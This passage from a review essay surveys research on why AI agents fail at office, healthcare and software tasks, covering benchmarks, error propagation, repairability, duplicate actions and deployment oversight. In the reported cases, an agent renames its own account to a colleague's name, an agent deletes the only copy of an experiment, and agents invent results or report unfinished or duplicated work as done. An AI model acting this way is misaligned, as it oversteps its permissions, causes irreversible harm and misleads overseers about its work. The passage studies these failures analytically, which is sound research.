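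METR still expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. It warns that an agent with a two-hour horizon on METR's tasks cannot do everything a person can do in two hours. Those tasks have clear instructions and automatic grading, while most jobs involve other people and results that software cannot score. In METR's tests, agents did worse on messier tasks, and their success dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole. These findings suggest lower success in much office work, but they concern how tasks are set up and graded, and agents would have the same problems with a messy software task.

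### Calendar tasks

*Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in three harnesses on 580 short scenarios from six office domains: calendars, email, customer service, finance, business data and internal company knowledge. Agents did worst on calendars in all 18 combinations of model and harness. They averaged about 55% there, compared with 78% in finance.

A model's overall average usually varied by only two or three points across the three harnesses. But the grading may have made calendar tasks look harder, because an agent had to make the same tool calls as a reference solution. An agent that created a meeting without first checking for conflicts failed, even if the time was free and the meeting ended up in the right place. A check of the final state would have passed that run. Missing tool calls were the most common kind of failure for every model, although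 weaker models also often repeated calls.

Strict rules about tool calls cannot explain the whole gap. The grader scored the agents' replies separately, and they were correct about 70% of the time for calendars and 87% for finance.

Scenario length might explain more of the gap between domains. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.3% on scenarios with one dependent step and 51.2% on those with seven. Naik and colleagues did not match the domains for length, and calendar tasks may need more dependent steps because an agent has to check several people's times before it can book a meeting. They also changed the tool responses in 31% of the scenarios, for example by adding errors or leaving out data, and these changes may affect some domains more than others.

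Claude Sonnet 4.5 both generated the scenarios and graded the results, so the same model's standard for a correct solution shaped both steps. Its grades matched human judgments in 56 of 60 sampled cases. Most of the researchers work for Vectara, which sells one of the three harnesses.

### Finance and healthcare with the same traps

Bousetouane (2026), in *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith*, found almost the same failure rate in finance and healthcare. Agents made a serious mistake in 41.6% of 5,002 finance turns and 41.9% of 4,998 healthcare turns. The mistakes included unsafe actions, misused tools and invented facts.

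The test used the same three open models, harness and grading in both domains. But it consisted of traps designed to make agents fail, so the rates do not show how often agents fail at ordinary work. Bousetouane says little about how the 10,000 turns were produced. If the harness generated similar traps for both domains and changed only the setting, similar failure rates would be unsurprising. The test also counted mistakes in single turns, so it cannot show whether errors spread further in one domain than in the other.

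Instructions and tools mattered far more than the domain in this test. Agents made mistakes in 65.7% of turns when they had vague instructions, loosely described tools and few safeguards, but in only 17.8% with a fuller setup. For the two larger models, the rate fell from about 49% to less than 1%. The weak setup was deliberately poor, so a competent developer would gain less from improving their own. Small language models graded the answers, and Bousetouane works for the company that develops the harness, so the company has an interest in showing that a fuller setup reduces mistakes.

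### The same kind of work in 15 fields

Healthcare scores can also be low for reasons that have little to do with medicine. In *AgenticDataBench*, Sun, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 344 data analysis tasks in 15 fields. They used all 12 combinations of three models and four harnesses in every field. Average scores ranged from about 20% for real estate to 69% for monitoring loan risk. Healthcare had the second-lowest score, at 28%.

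Online retail was almost as low, at 30%, but in Thinkingbox-Bench, retail was the easiest domain by a wide margin. Handling a shop's refund requests requires different skills from working with its sales data, so a result for "retail" in one kind of work may not apply to another.

The researchers also built the tasks differently across fields. Five fields, including loan risk, use real business tasks from the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group. For the other ten, including healthcare and online retail, the researchers refined tasks that language models had generated from public data. Each field also averages 23 tasks, so a few unusually hard ones can move its score considerably.

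Sun and colleagues found that healthcare had the highest share of failures in which an agent saw an error message but could not fix its own error. Many of these errors came from unusual file formats, such as ARFF, which agents often failed to read correctly. An agent that cannot open a patient data file fails before it has to make any medical judgement, so a tool that converts the file could remove the problem without making the agent better at medicine.

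## Where errors enter and why they persist: studies of failed runs

An agent that can't open a patient data file and an agent that misjudges a treatment both score zero. Researchers have to read the whole trajectory to tell these failures apart and to see whether an early error spoiled later work. Reading it can also reveal damage that a passing score hides. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that ran out of disk space while building a software project and deleted the largest directory it could find. The agent passed the test, even though the directory held the only copy of a long-running experiment.

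χ-Bench and HORIZON sort failed runs into categories, which shows what went wrong but usually not where it began. Wang and colleagues found 44 failed runs with "incorrect verification", in which an agent checked a wrong result and approved it. The first error was a wrong decision in 16 of these runs and an invented fact in another 16. In the rest, the problem began when an agent passed on a garbled task (6 runs), misread a result (4) or started from a faulty brief (2). To catch these errors, a checker would have had to look at something different in each group.

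### The agent that renamed itself

The run with the renamed chat account, mentioned earlier, comes from TheAgentCompany's simulated software company. The fault was that the agent changed its own account name to Alex Turner, the name of the colleague it was supposed to ask for help. It could do this because it was logged into the company chat as an administrator.

The agent sent its question to the wrong colleague and from then on acted as though it had asked Turner. It spent 81 turns waiting for a reply, which would have been reasonable if the message had reached him. When the run ended after 22 minutes, the agent had copied nothing and had not restored the account's name.

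Only two of the agent's 98 actions, the renaming and the message, changed anything outside its own working text. Twice, the results on its screen showed that something was wrong, and the agent did not react either time. The number of steps explains little about a run like this. The r^H formula treats every action as another chance to go wrong, but this agent went wrong near the start and could have noticed at dozens of later steps.

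### Ninety-five failed runs

Wang and colleagues applied the same kind of analysis to 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. Two of the systems produced 88 of these runs, which come from Who&When, a public collection of failed attempts to answer research questions, most of them requiring a web search. One of the two, Magentic-One, has a lead agent that directs a web surfer, a file reader and a programmer, and its median run had 33 steps. The other, CaptainAgent, has a manager that assembles a team of experts, and its median run had nine steps.

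Claude read each run in full and recorded the earliest fault that contributed to the final failure. The median fault came 18% of the way through the run, around the second step of nine or the sixth of 33. Wrong decisions made with adequate information accounted for 42% of the faults, invented facts or results for 26%, and misread or overlooked results for 11%. Some agents invented an input, such as the file location "path_to_local_copy", and gave it to a tool that then reported success.

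In 74 of the runs, agents kept the wrong information and used it again, as with the two Daniel Kims. The median distance from the fault to the visible failure was two-thirds of the run. Much of that distance comes from how Wang and colleagues defined the visible failure, as the final output or the end of the run, so it doesn't necessarily reflect a long trail of damage. If an agent misreads the question at step two and then answers the wrong question without further mistakes, the distance is still nearly the whole run.

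### Evidence that no agent used

In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), a message or tool result contradicted the error before the run failed. Agents acted on this evidence in only seven runs. In 41 runs an agent received it and never mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on, together 88% of the 68. In one of these 60 runs, an agent checking a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

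An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, and agents responded in 34, usually by retrying or making a new plan. None of the responses fully removed the wrong information. The new plan typically changed the next action but still relied on the old belief, so the agent fell back into the same loop.

Wang and colleagues studied only failed runs, and for each one they recorded a fault whose consequences lasted to the end. An error that the agents had completely repaired could not qualify, so the absence of successful repairs is less surprising than it looks. The result shows how the recorded errors persisted, but it cannot show how often agents repair their errors. The 72% figure also reflects hindsight, because Claude knew that every run had failed, and a contradictory line is easier to spot with that knowledge than during the run.

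Rahman and colleagues collected 2,518 trajectories, including successful runs, from software engineering, work in a computer terminal and biological data analysis. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each. Agents still completed the task in 30.5% of the runs that contained a mistake, and in 38.5% they never noticed it. A step counted as a mistake only if it led away from every path that could still solve the task. This excludes small slips, so recovery should be rarer than in studies that count every error, such as the one in which desktop and web agents repaired about half of their errors.

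Rahman and colleagues also found that a step was 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong after a wrong step as after a correct one. Part of this difference could come from pooling good and bad runs. If 1% of steps are wrong in 90% of runs and 60% are wrong in the other 10%, the ratio is about 15 even if no step affects the next.

Many unrepaired errors seem to do no harm. In *ReflectPO*, a language model judged Qwen3-8B's τ²-bench runs and found errors in 96% of them, with a complete repair in only 3.4% of the runs that had errors. If every unrepaired error made a run fail, Qwen3-8B would have completed about 7% of its tasks, but it completed about a third in the paper's main tests. Either about a quarter of all runs succeeded despite an unrepaired error, or the judge marked correct steps as wrong.

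### How far the 95 runs can be trusted

Wang and colleagues checked 11 of the runs by hand, but they did not measure how often people annotating the same runs by the same rules would agree with Claude. Claude rated its confidence as high in only 38 of the records. Each record points to a specific line of the trajectory, so others can verify it.

The sample is also narrow. Wang and colleagues covered about half of the runs they had prepared. Hardly any of the runs in the sample involved office work, and none changed a shared system. The 95 runs therefore provide no measure of the kind of damage seen in the renamed account, which comes from a different collection.

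Agents may make their first error later in customer service than when answering research questions. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compared trajectories from four existing benchmarks. On web and encyclopedia questions, many first errors came at the first step, often because the agent wrote an invalid tool call or had no workable search strategy. In τ²-bench's customer service conversations, the first error tended to come later, when the agent broke a policy or misunderstood a new request from the customer.

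### Why blame is hard to assign

In the Texas trip described earlier, the agent writes the wrong arrival date in its notebook and later books an apartment for the wrong nights. The error began with the notebook entry, but the agent could also have prevented the failure at the booking step by checking the flight first.

The people who labelled the Who&When runs looked for the step whose correction would have avoided the failure, which requires judging how a run that never took place would have gone. Wang and colleagues looked for the earliest relevant fault. The two definitions led to the same step in only 40 of 88 runs. Claude chose an earlier step than the labellers in 37, usually because a plan or list of facts already contained the wrong assumption behind the labelled step. It chose a later step in 11, mostly because the agents had repaired the labelled error and then failed for another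 reason. The two choices were at most one step apart in 66% of the short CaptainAgent runs but only 45% of the longer Magentic-One runs.

Some failures have no single cause. In 26 or 34 of the 95 runs (the paper gives both numbers), Wang and colleagues found a second, unrelated fault that contributed to the failure. Correcting only the first fault might not have prevented those failures. Rahman and colleagues also describe failures without any one decisive mistake.

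Errors can also come from the harness. A text search of the full Who&When collection showed that 26 of its 58 Magentic-One runs ended when the model provider's content filter rejected a request from the lead agent. In 25 of them, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Human annotators held an agent other than the lead agent responsible in 21 of these 25 runs. Those agents may have made real mistakes earlier, but they did not write the answer that was scored.

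### Can a model find the first error?

Reading thousands of trajectories by hand is too slow, so developers want models to do it. Fan and colleagues built a test of how well models do this, using 1,000 trajectories with 8,509 steps in total. Two experts independently labelled each step as correct, neutral or wrong, and agreed on 89.1% of them. The neutral label covers reasonable exploration that leads nowhere, such as opening a valid web address that turns out to be dead.

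After a wrong step, the experts also marked every later step that depended on it as wrong, until the agent corrected the error or moved on to something unrelated. By this standard, 48% of steps in failed τ²-bench runs were wrong. Some of those steps were marked wrong only because they depended on an earlier error, so the figure is not a count of separate mistakes. In successful runs, 8% of steps were wrong, which again shows that agents can make errors and still succeed.

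Fan and colleagues asked 20 models to label the same steps. The best, a version of Gemini 3 Flash that reasons before answering, matched the experts on 81.6% of steps but identified the first error in only 65.8% of runs. The 65.8% includes runs where the right answer was that there were no errors. Models tended to label steps as correct too readily and had trouble telling harmless exploration from mistakes.

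These trajectories averaged 8.5 steps. Rahman and colleagues collected longer runs, averaging about 30 steps, and the best of six leading models found the first mistake in 26.8% of software runs and 32.3% of terminal runs. The two tests used different models and tasks, so length may not explain the whole gap. A small model that Rahman and colleagues trained to find the first mistake did better than all six, so large general-purpose models may lack training for this task.

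These scores cast doubt on one proposed remedy, an independent judge that reads the unused evidence. Wang and colleagues estimated that such a judge could have caught the problem in 70 of their 95 runs, but they did not test one. A judge would not always need to find the exact step where the error occurred, since detecting a problem may be enough to stop a bad action. But it would also need to avoid interrupting good runs, and Rahman and colleagues found that every model they tested either raised too many false alarms or missed real failures.

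Agents may be even worse at judging themselves. *Do LLMs Catch Their Own Mistakes?* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) introduced ReflecTool-Bench, a set of 968 conversations about tool use in ten domains, with errors planted in them. The twelve models tested did much worse when looking for mistakes in their own earlier tool use than when criticising somebody else's conversation. They reliably identified errors made by the user but had trouble with errors made by the assistant. This could help explain why agents in the 95 runs ignored contradictory evidence, and it is a reason to have a separate model do the checking. However, planted errors may be easier or harder to notice than the ones agents make by themselves.

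### Drifting from the usual path

In *Capable but Unreliable*, Lee (2026) argues that many failures build up gradually. The data come from Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 tasks in everyday and professional software, on which 22 models attempted each task three times. Lee selected the 515 pairs of model and task in which some runs succeeded and others failed. Neither the model's ability nor the task's difficulty can explain a difference between runs in the same pair.

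For each task, Lee defined the usual path as the set of tools used in more than half of the successful runs by other model families. A run's score is the number of tools it shares with the usual path, divided by the number of distinct tools in the two combined. If the usual path has three tools and a run uses two of them plus one other, the score is 2/4, or 0.5.

Successful runs scored 0.060 higher than failed ones on average, but the gap was not detectable in the first half of a run. After an agent called an unusual tool, the chance that its next call was also unusual rose by 22.7 percentage points, from a baseline of 18.1%. Lee concludes that random variation pushes a capable agent off the path, that each departure makes another more likely, and that the accumulated drift causes the failure.

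The comparison shows that runs differ by chance, but it does not show that leaving the usual path causes them to fail. Misreading a file, for example, may lead an agent both to try unusual tools and to give a wrong answer. Lee acknowledges that some unobserved event in a run could cause both the drift and the failure, and proposes an experiment that would put drifting agents back on the usual path.

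The score also partly measures the failure itself. In Lee's example, an agent had to fetch some data, write it to a file and finish. The failed run matched the successful one for five steps, then fetched a web page in the wrong format, made 32 more unusual calls and never wrote the file. It scored low partly because it never used the file-writing tool, but not writing the file is the failure the score is supposed to explain.

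The score Lee uses depends only on the names of the tools. An agent that looks up the wrong Daniel Kim uses the same tools as one that looks up the right one, so its score stays high while it works on the wrong account. Lee takes the absence of an early gap in the scores as evidence against a single early mistake, but the result is also compatible with the early faults that Wang and colleagues found.

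Lee estimates that restarting the one-third of runs that had strayed furthest would raise their success rate from 44.9% to 53.7%. Lee calculated this gain rather than testing it, and assumed that restarted runs would follow the path as closely as successful ones do. The mixed pairs succeeded in 49.4% of runs overall, so a restart that only gave the agent another try might achieve about half of the estimated gain.

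Even if Lee is right about the cause, such drift would explain only a minority of Toolathlon's failures. About 85% of failed runs came from model-task pairs in which the model failed all three times. Some of those models might have succeeded on a fourth attempt, but many probably lacked a skill or made the same wrong judgement every time.

### Could a later step have repaired the damage?

Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026), in *SecondChance*, tested directly whether agents' errors can be repaired. They took 129 errors that agents had made on their own in τ²-bench, BFCL and AppWorld, restored the software to its state just after each error, and had other models take over. For 57 errors, they carried out a working repair in advance. For 15, they proved from the software's code that no repair was possible. They could not determine whether the other 57 were repairable, so between 12% and 56% of the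 errors were beyond repair. They chose the errors for variety, so this range does not show how common irreparable errors are in ordinary use.

The researchers also followed 30 BFCL runs state by state. In nine, the wrong action immediately made repair impossible. In 14, the error was still repairable when the run ended. They did not establish either outcome for the other seven. They found no run in which an error started out repairable and became permanent at a later step, but the sample is small and the simulated apps are simpler than an insurer's systems.

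Agents rarely made the repairs that were available. Without help, GPT-6.1 Sol, the best of 12 models, fully recovered from 16% of errors. With a repair plan, it fully recovered from 27%. Full recovery meant correcting the error, finishing the task, leaving other records intact and, where there was a customer, telling them about the error. Of the 57 errors with a known repair, 12 were not corrected by any model, even with a plan.

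On the τ²-bench errors, 11 of the 12 models made no corrections even when told exactly which action had been wrong, so failing to notice the error was only part of the problem. The other model, GPT-6.1 Sol, corrected 24% of the errors without help, 29% after a general warning and 37% when told which action was wrong. Most of the other models were small or old, so newer agents may also make better use of such information.

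*SABER* (2026) compared successful and failed runs on the original τ-bench and found that each additional departure in an action that changes records lowered the odds of success by up to 92% on airline tasks and 96% on retail tasks. At those upper limits, an 80% chance of success would fall to about 24% on airline tasks and 14% on retail tasks. These are statistical associations, and harder tasks may produce both more departures and more failures.

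In about three-quarters of the runs that Wang and colleagues read, an agent made a wrong judgement and later steps reused it. The results from Dokme and colleagues suggest that agents often fail because they carry forward such errors when they could have fixed them. The share of failures that no later step could have prevented is much less certain, because nobody has measured both how errors spread and whether they can be repaired on the same representative set of runs. That share is probably larger in insurance work, where an agent cannot take back a submitted request, than in the web research that makes up most of the 95 runs.

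## Why software may be easier, and experiments that test the reasons

Comparisons between domains give mixed evidence on whether software is easier for agents. METR found much longer time horizons in software than in computer use, but in *Beyond pass@1* software scores fell further than document scores as tasks got longer. Where agents do perform better in software, five features of the work could explain why.

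| Feature of software work | What an experiment should find if it matters |
|---|---|
| Tests give quick, cheap feedback | Office agents do better when something checks their work before it takes effect, and programming agents do worse without tests |
| Version control, which stores every earlier version of the code, makes errors reversible | Office agents do better when they can undo a step, and programming agents do worse when they can't |
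| The rules are written down | Agents do worse when they lose access to written rules |
| Training data are plentiful | Practice at office work narrows the gap |
| No second person holds hidden information | Agents do better when they know from the start what the customer or colleague knows |

A full test would change the same feature in both software and office work and see whether the gap between them closes. Most of the experiments below change a feature only in office work, so they can show that it matters but not how much of the gap it explains.

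### Practice in five invented companies

Li and colleagues measured the effect of practice in Thinkingbox, the simulator behind their benchmark of five invented companies. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, on 187 tasks separate from the 507 test tasks. The model attempted each task eight times and earned a reward only when a run passed every check. Training then made the choices in the rewarded runs more likely.

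| Domain | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Retail | 64.0% | 67.9% |
| Car insurance | 47.9% | 56.5% |
| Hotel bookings | 53.4% | 62.7% |
| Bank's IT support | 47.9% | 62.4% |
| Consulting firm's IT and HR | 45.7% | 54.5% |
| All tasks | 51.7% | 60.8% |

The trained model did better overall than GPT-6 Astra, which scored 58.3%. Retail had been the easiest domain and gained the least, so its lead over the average of the other four shrank from about 15 points to nine. This would be expected if part of the lead came from familiarity with shopping tasks. The choice of training tasks may also have contributed, because Li and colleagues left out tasks that the model almost always or almost never completed, which probably removed more of the retail tasks than of the others.

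A much smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, improved from 5.7% to 13.3%. More than half of that gain came from retail, where it improved from 19.9% to 41.9%. In insurance it reached only 4.7%. A model that almost never completes an insurance task receives almost no reward there, so it has little to learn from.

The scores before and after training come from the same five companies. They show that training helps with new tasks in those settings, but not whether it would help at a sixth company or in a hospital. Training a model on four of the companies and testing it on the fifth would be a first step towards finding out.

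This kind of training also depends on automatic grading. Programming tasks often come with tests that can supply the reward. For office work, Li and colleagues had to build the companies' databases and write the checks, and they kept only tasks with a single correct final state. A request with several defensible outcomes is harder to turn into training data. Software may therefore have plentiful training data partly because its tests are quick, so the two may not be separate advantages.

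Making office tools look like programming tools did not help. Chen and colleagues turned all the χ-Bench tools into typed commands like those programmers use and ran GPT-5.5 on the 75 healthcare tasks again. Its success rate fell from 32.0% to 25.3% in utilisation management and from 29.3% to 28.0% in prior authorisation, but rose from 1.3% to 4.0% in care management.

### Taking away the handbook

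χ-Bench's handbook also allows a test of written rules. Chen and colleagues removed the part that describes how to do each job, then the medical library, and then both, and tested GPT-5.5 each time.

In utilisation management, where the agent reviews requests for the insurer, removing the job procedures cut success from 32.0% (24 of 75 runs) to 17.3% (13 of 75). Removing the medical library, which holds medical policies and drug criteria, made almost no difference. Written procedures therefore seem to matter for this job, although 25 tasks are too few to measure the effect precisely.

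In prior authorisation, however, GPT-5.5 did slightly better with both parts missing than with only one missing. According to Chen and colleagues, an agent with one part left checked exhaustively and refused to submit the request when it was unsure, while an agent with neither part submitted it and the grader accepted the result. A real clinic might prefer an agent that stops when unsure. In care management, GPT-5.5 failed nearly every task no matter what it could read.

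The experiment supports the idea that writing rules down helps agents. It does not show that written rules explain software's advantage. The simulated hospital and insurer already have far more written guidance than many programming projects, and agents still fail most of the tasks. Software may differ more in how it enforces rules. Code that breaks the rules of its language usually fails to run, whereas an agent can misread an insurance policy and still file a valid form.

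Chen and colleagues also tried worked examples. For each job, they took three successful runs, rewrote them as guides, and told the agents to read either one or all three. They then tested the agents on the 66 remaining tasks.

| Agent | No examples | One example | Three examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 18.2% | 17.7% | 15.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21.2% | 18.2% | 17.7% |
| GLM-5.1 | 13.6% | 13.6% | 14.6% |

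None of the agents gained more than a point. In HealthAdminBench, by contrast, agents completed more than 90% of tasks when the instructions spelled out the steps. Those instructions described the task the agent had to do. When an agent is given a worked example from a different case, it still has to work out which parts apply to the new patient.

### When the confirmation gets lost

A direct test of reversibility would give agents the same office task with and without an undo button. Two papers from autumn 2026 test a narrower problem, in which an agent does not know whether its action has taken effect. For example, a payment service charges a customer at the agent's request, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. The agent sees only a timeout, and if it tries again, the customer may pay twice.

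*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) ran each task once normally and once with a lost confirmation. The main experiment used 12 tasks and two small Llama models. The agents completed 83.5% of the normal runs. When the normal run succeeded, they completed only 46.7% of the matching runs with a lost confirmation. Under the simplest recovery method, which resends a failed call up to three times, 53.3% of runs repeated an action. That figure reflects the retry method as well as the models' judgement.

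The damage from a repeated request depended on the system that received it. Tasks in Git (a version control program), a database and a cloud service produced no duplicates, because the second attempt either left the same state as the first or a rule blocked it. In a customer relationship management (CRM) task that required the agent to renew a customer's service agreement, every run with simple retries produced a duplicate and none recovered. This fits the idea that more mistakes are harmless in programmers' tools.

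However, a business system can offer the same protection. The usual method is an idempotency key, a unique label that the agent attaches to a request. If the service receives the same label again, it returns the original result instead of acting twice. Only three of the 12 services originally supported keys. Sah and colleagues extended this protection to all 12 and tested two newer models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2. Recovery rose from 33.2% to 97.2%, and no action happened twice.

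Programmers' tools also offered little protection when a fault interrupted an action partway through. Git left a lock file that blocked the next attempt, and the database kept a partly created table. Sah and colleagues tested four tasks this way, all involving software or data systems, and simple retries recovered none of the runs.

### Why checking first is not always enough

In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Jiapeng Li (2026) tested nine models on six simulated services, including billing, email and software deployment. The models were told that every action should happen exactly once, and could choose how to respond to a fault. When an action's confirmation was lost, the six leading models repeated the action in only 0.5% of runs, because they usually checked the records before trying again. Two weaker models repeated it in 18% of runs.

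Checking works less well when the first request is still on its way. The agent looks at the records, finds nothing and sends the request again, and then both arrive. The leading models duplicated the action in 56% of such runs. When the network itself delivered a request twice, without any error message, the rate was 74%.

Li proves that no amount of checking can fully solve the problem of delayed requests. Suppose a request to send an invoice times out at noon. It may be lost, or it may arrive at 12:10, and until then the records look the same either way. An agent that always finishes the job when the request is lost must eventually send it again, say at 12:05. If the first request then arrives at 12:10, the customer gets two invoices. In general, if the agent always finishes within time T after the timeout and the records take time λ to show a new action, the agent will duplicate any request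 delayed by more than T + λ. Waiting longer is safe only if somebody knows the longest possible delay.

Keys solve this problem because the service ignores whichever copy arrives second. When every service that needed them accepted keys, agents used them 98% of the time, and the share of runs with a duplicate fell from 28% to 4%. In the original setup, the billing service accepted keys but the software deployment service did not, so the business tool was better protected than the programmers' tool. A company can therefore make some office work safer by having its services accept keys, without waiting for a better model.

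An undo button might not have helped the agents in this experiment much. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, they reported completing the task, which suggests that most did not know they had anything to undo. Even a perfect undo would leave some harm. Li counts a refunded double charge as a duplicate because the customer still paid twice for a while.

### Adding a check to office work

A programming agent can run tests and correct its code before anybody uses it. Sah and colleagues tried a simpler check, in which the agent's software looks for signs that an action has already happened before repeating it. On the four software and data tasks, this raised recovery after a lost confirmation from 43% to 75%. When the fault came halfway through an action, the check recovered 26% of runs, all in the cloud task. In the Git task, the lock file still blocked any new attempt. In the storage task,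 the check could not detect the unfinished upload, and the agent sent the file again. Sah and colleagues added this method after their main study, so it still needs to be confirmed separately.

This check can show that an action happened but, unlike a programming test, not whether it was the right action. An agent that refunded the wrong customer would still pass. The fixed rule checks in *Reason Less, Verify More*, which helped agents with airline tasks, are closer to programming tests because they check whether an action follows the policy. But somebody has to write each rule as code, which is easier for a fare restriction than for a medical judgement.

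A check can also mislead. Among actions with no protection against repeats, Li found that the leading models duplicated 28% when they could check a record that updated immediately, 31% when the record was slow to update, and only 13% when there was no record. Without a record, they asked a human operator in 87% of cases, and the operator could see what had happened. Feedback therefore has to arrive at the right time and measure the right thing, and feedback from a good software test usually does both.

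### A second agent as reviewer

Using a team of agents is another way to add checking. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study from Google and MIT, compared single agents with teams that had the same computing budget. The current version covers 260 combinations of model, team structure and benchmark, up from 180 in the first. In one structure, several agents work separately and the system joins their answers without comparing them. In another, a lead agent divides up the work and reviews the results. The table shows average success for a single agent and for a team with a lead agent.

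| Work | One agent | Team with a lead agent |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% |
| Common business tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 50.6% |
| Work in a computer terminal | 34.4% | 27.8% |

A lead agent helped greatly with financial analysis but made almost no difference to business tasks. It should have helped with both if office agents mainly lacked a reviewer. Kim and colleagues attribute the pattern to how easily the work divides. Three agents can study a company's legal filings, news and operations at the same time, but the planning tasks have steps that must be done in order. In one example, a single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and made the item in three turns, while a team assigned separate agents to look up the recipe and check the inventory. The lead agent both divides and reviews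 the work, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the review.

The paper also reports that teams of separate agents amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with a lead agent. These figures estimate how much extra computing work poor coordination causes, based on the amount of text in the runs. They do not measure how many more tasks fail. On average, single agents failed 53.4% of tasks and teams of separate agents failed 63.0%, or 1.18 times as many. Kim and colleagues give a range of about 1.1 to 1.3 for this ratio.

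The larger measure did not help predict success either. In a statistical model that also included efficiency, message traffic and other team features, the effect of error amplification was indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.66). The study's evidence that errors cascade through teams is therefore much weaker than a 17-fold increase suggests. The software and terminal results also come from only 20 tasks per combination.

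### Adding a notebook

Agents may also fail at long office tasks because they forget things, in which case better notes should help. *Beyond pass@1* tested this by giving agents a tool for saving notes, which the harness then showed them at every turn. On tasks that take people more than 30 minutes, the tool lowered the scores of six of the ten models and made little difference to the other four. Kimi K2.5 fell from 0.85 to 0.71 and Mistral 24B from 0.71 to 0.58, but two of the six declines were only 0.03.

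The paper's explanation is that writing and rereading notes used up steps and space. The setup made notes take up more space, because each one counted again at every turn towards the harness's limit on how much text the model could read. The same limit kept the runs fairly short, so much of what the agents wrote down was probably still visible without the notes. In Vending-Bench, agents lose sight of old messages and can't recover an old price or delivery date unless they saved it. The result is a good reason not to add a notebook by default, but weak evidence that memory doesn't matter in office work.

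### Information that somebody else holds

An agent fixing a program can often find what it needs in the code, while an agent serving a customer may have to ask the right question. *CRMArena-Pro* comes close to testing this difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much worse in the multi-turn version, where it had to ask for the details, than in the single-turn version. But the experiment does not separate the effect of hidden information from that of a longer conversation.

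χ-Bench provides some evidence against the idea that any conversation with another person is an obstacle. Its utilisation management tasks start at different stages of a case, and some begin with the call in which the patient's doctor argues against a refusal. Chen and colleagues describe these as the hardest because of the adversarial conversation. Their table shows the opposite, with agents passing 56.1% of runs where the right outcome was approval and 53.9% where it was refusal. When a case began with the nurse's review, the corresponding figures were 22.2% and 9.4%. The call comes late in the process, which leaves the agent less to do, and each figure rests on very few tasks.

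A cleaner experiment would give the agent the other person's private facts at the start and keep the rest of the conversation the same. It should include programming tasks, because software work can also depend on what a colleague knows, as it did for the agent that renamed itself Alex Turner.

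## Reports from deployed agents

Nearly all the failures described so far happened in simulations. In a working company, a wrong refund costs real money, but the company can make the agent ask a person before issuing any refund. Records of deployed agents therefore mostly reflect what agents and people achieve together, so they are hard to compare with benchmark scores.

### A million tool calls

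Companies that sell models can see some of the work of deployed agents directly. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to classify 998,481 tool calls, randomly sampled from the service that other companies use to build Claude into their own software.

Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, while business intelligence, customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each had no more than a few percent. Cosmic, a software company that summarised the study, gives 49.7% for software, 9.1% for back-office automation and 4.3% for sales and customer records. Anthropic does not single out healthcare, and some healthcare work, such as preparing insurance authorisations, might count as back-office automation. One medical example in the study, retrieving patients' records, scored 4.4 out of 10 for risk, one of the higher averages, but only 3.2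 for autonomy, so the agents were mostly following explicit instructions.

About 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% seemed to involve a person in some way. The 73% is an upper limit because Claude sometimes classified calls as involving a person when none was involved. People were involved in 87% of calls for the simplest tasks and 67% of calls for complex tasks, so agents had less supervision on tasks that gave them more chances to make mistakes.

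Only 0.8% of the calls appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The share of tasks with an irreversible step could be higher, because one task can involve many calls. If an agent makes 60 calls to prepare an insurance request and one more to submit it, only 1.6% of its calls are irreversible, but every such task ends with an irreversible step. Programming agents also add many harmless calls to the total, because they edit the same files repeatedly.

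Anthropic could not reliably link the calls that belonged to one run, so it classified each call separately. The data cannot show whether a call relied on an earlier error or whether the task succeeded. They also cover only one company's models, and some calls came from tests rather than real work.

Whole sessions are visible only in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Half of its turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks, as judged by Claude itself, doubled between August and December, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. In software, at least, agents came to need less help without failing more often.

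### Why a small share of use does not prove fragility

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes industries other than software development as barely getting started with agents. The shares of tool calls do not support the conclusion that failures are the reason offices use few agents.

Reports from deployed agents measure calls rather than tasks. If customers run 100 software tasks with 20 calls each and 100 document tasks with six calls each, software makes up half of the tasks but 77% of the calls.

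Software engineers build agents, so they were the first to use them on a large scale, which partly explains why other fields use them less. Engineers can also run a program to see whether it works, whereas Anthropic notes that checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take significant effort. This could slow adoption even where agents are usually right, because a company that can't easily check the work can't tell how reliable it is. Poor feedback may also make agents fail more often, as the previous section discussed, so the difficulty of checking could contribute to both low use and high failure rates, even if neither causes the other.

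Heavy use is equally weak evidence of reliability, because a programmer can throw away three bad attempts and keep the fourth, and all four count toward software's share of use.

### How builders limit their agents

People who build agents can describe how they keep agents under control. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. Their main results use 86 survey responses about systems in production or pilot use. Every question was optional, so many percentages are based on fewer than 86 answers.

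Sixty people reported how many steps their agent takes before a person intervenes. 68% said at most ten, including 47% who said fewer than five. Research prototypes took many more steps.

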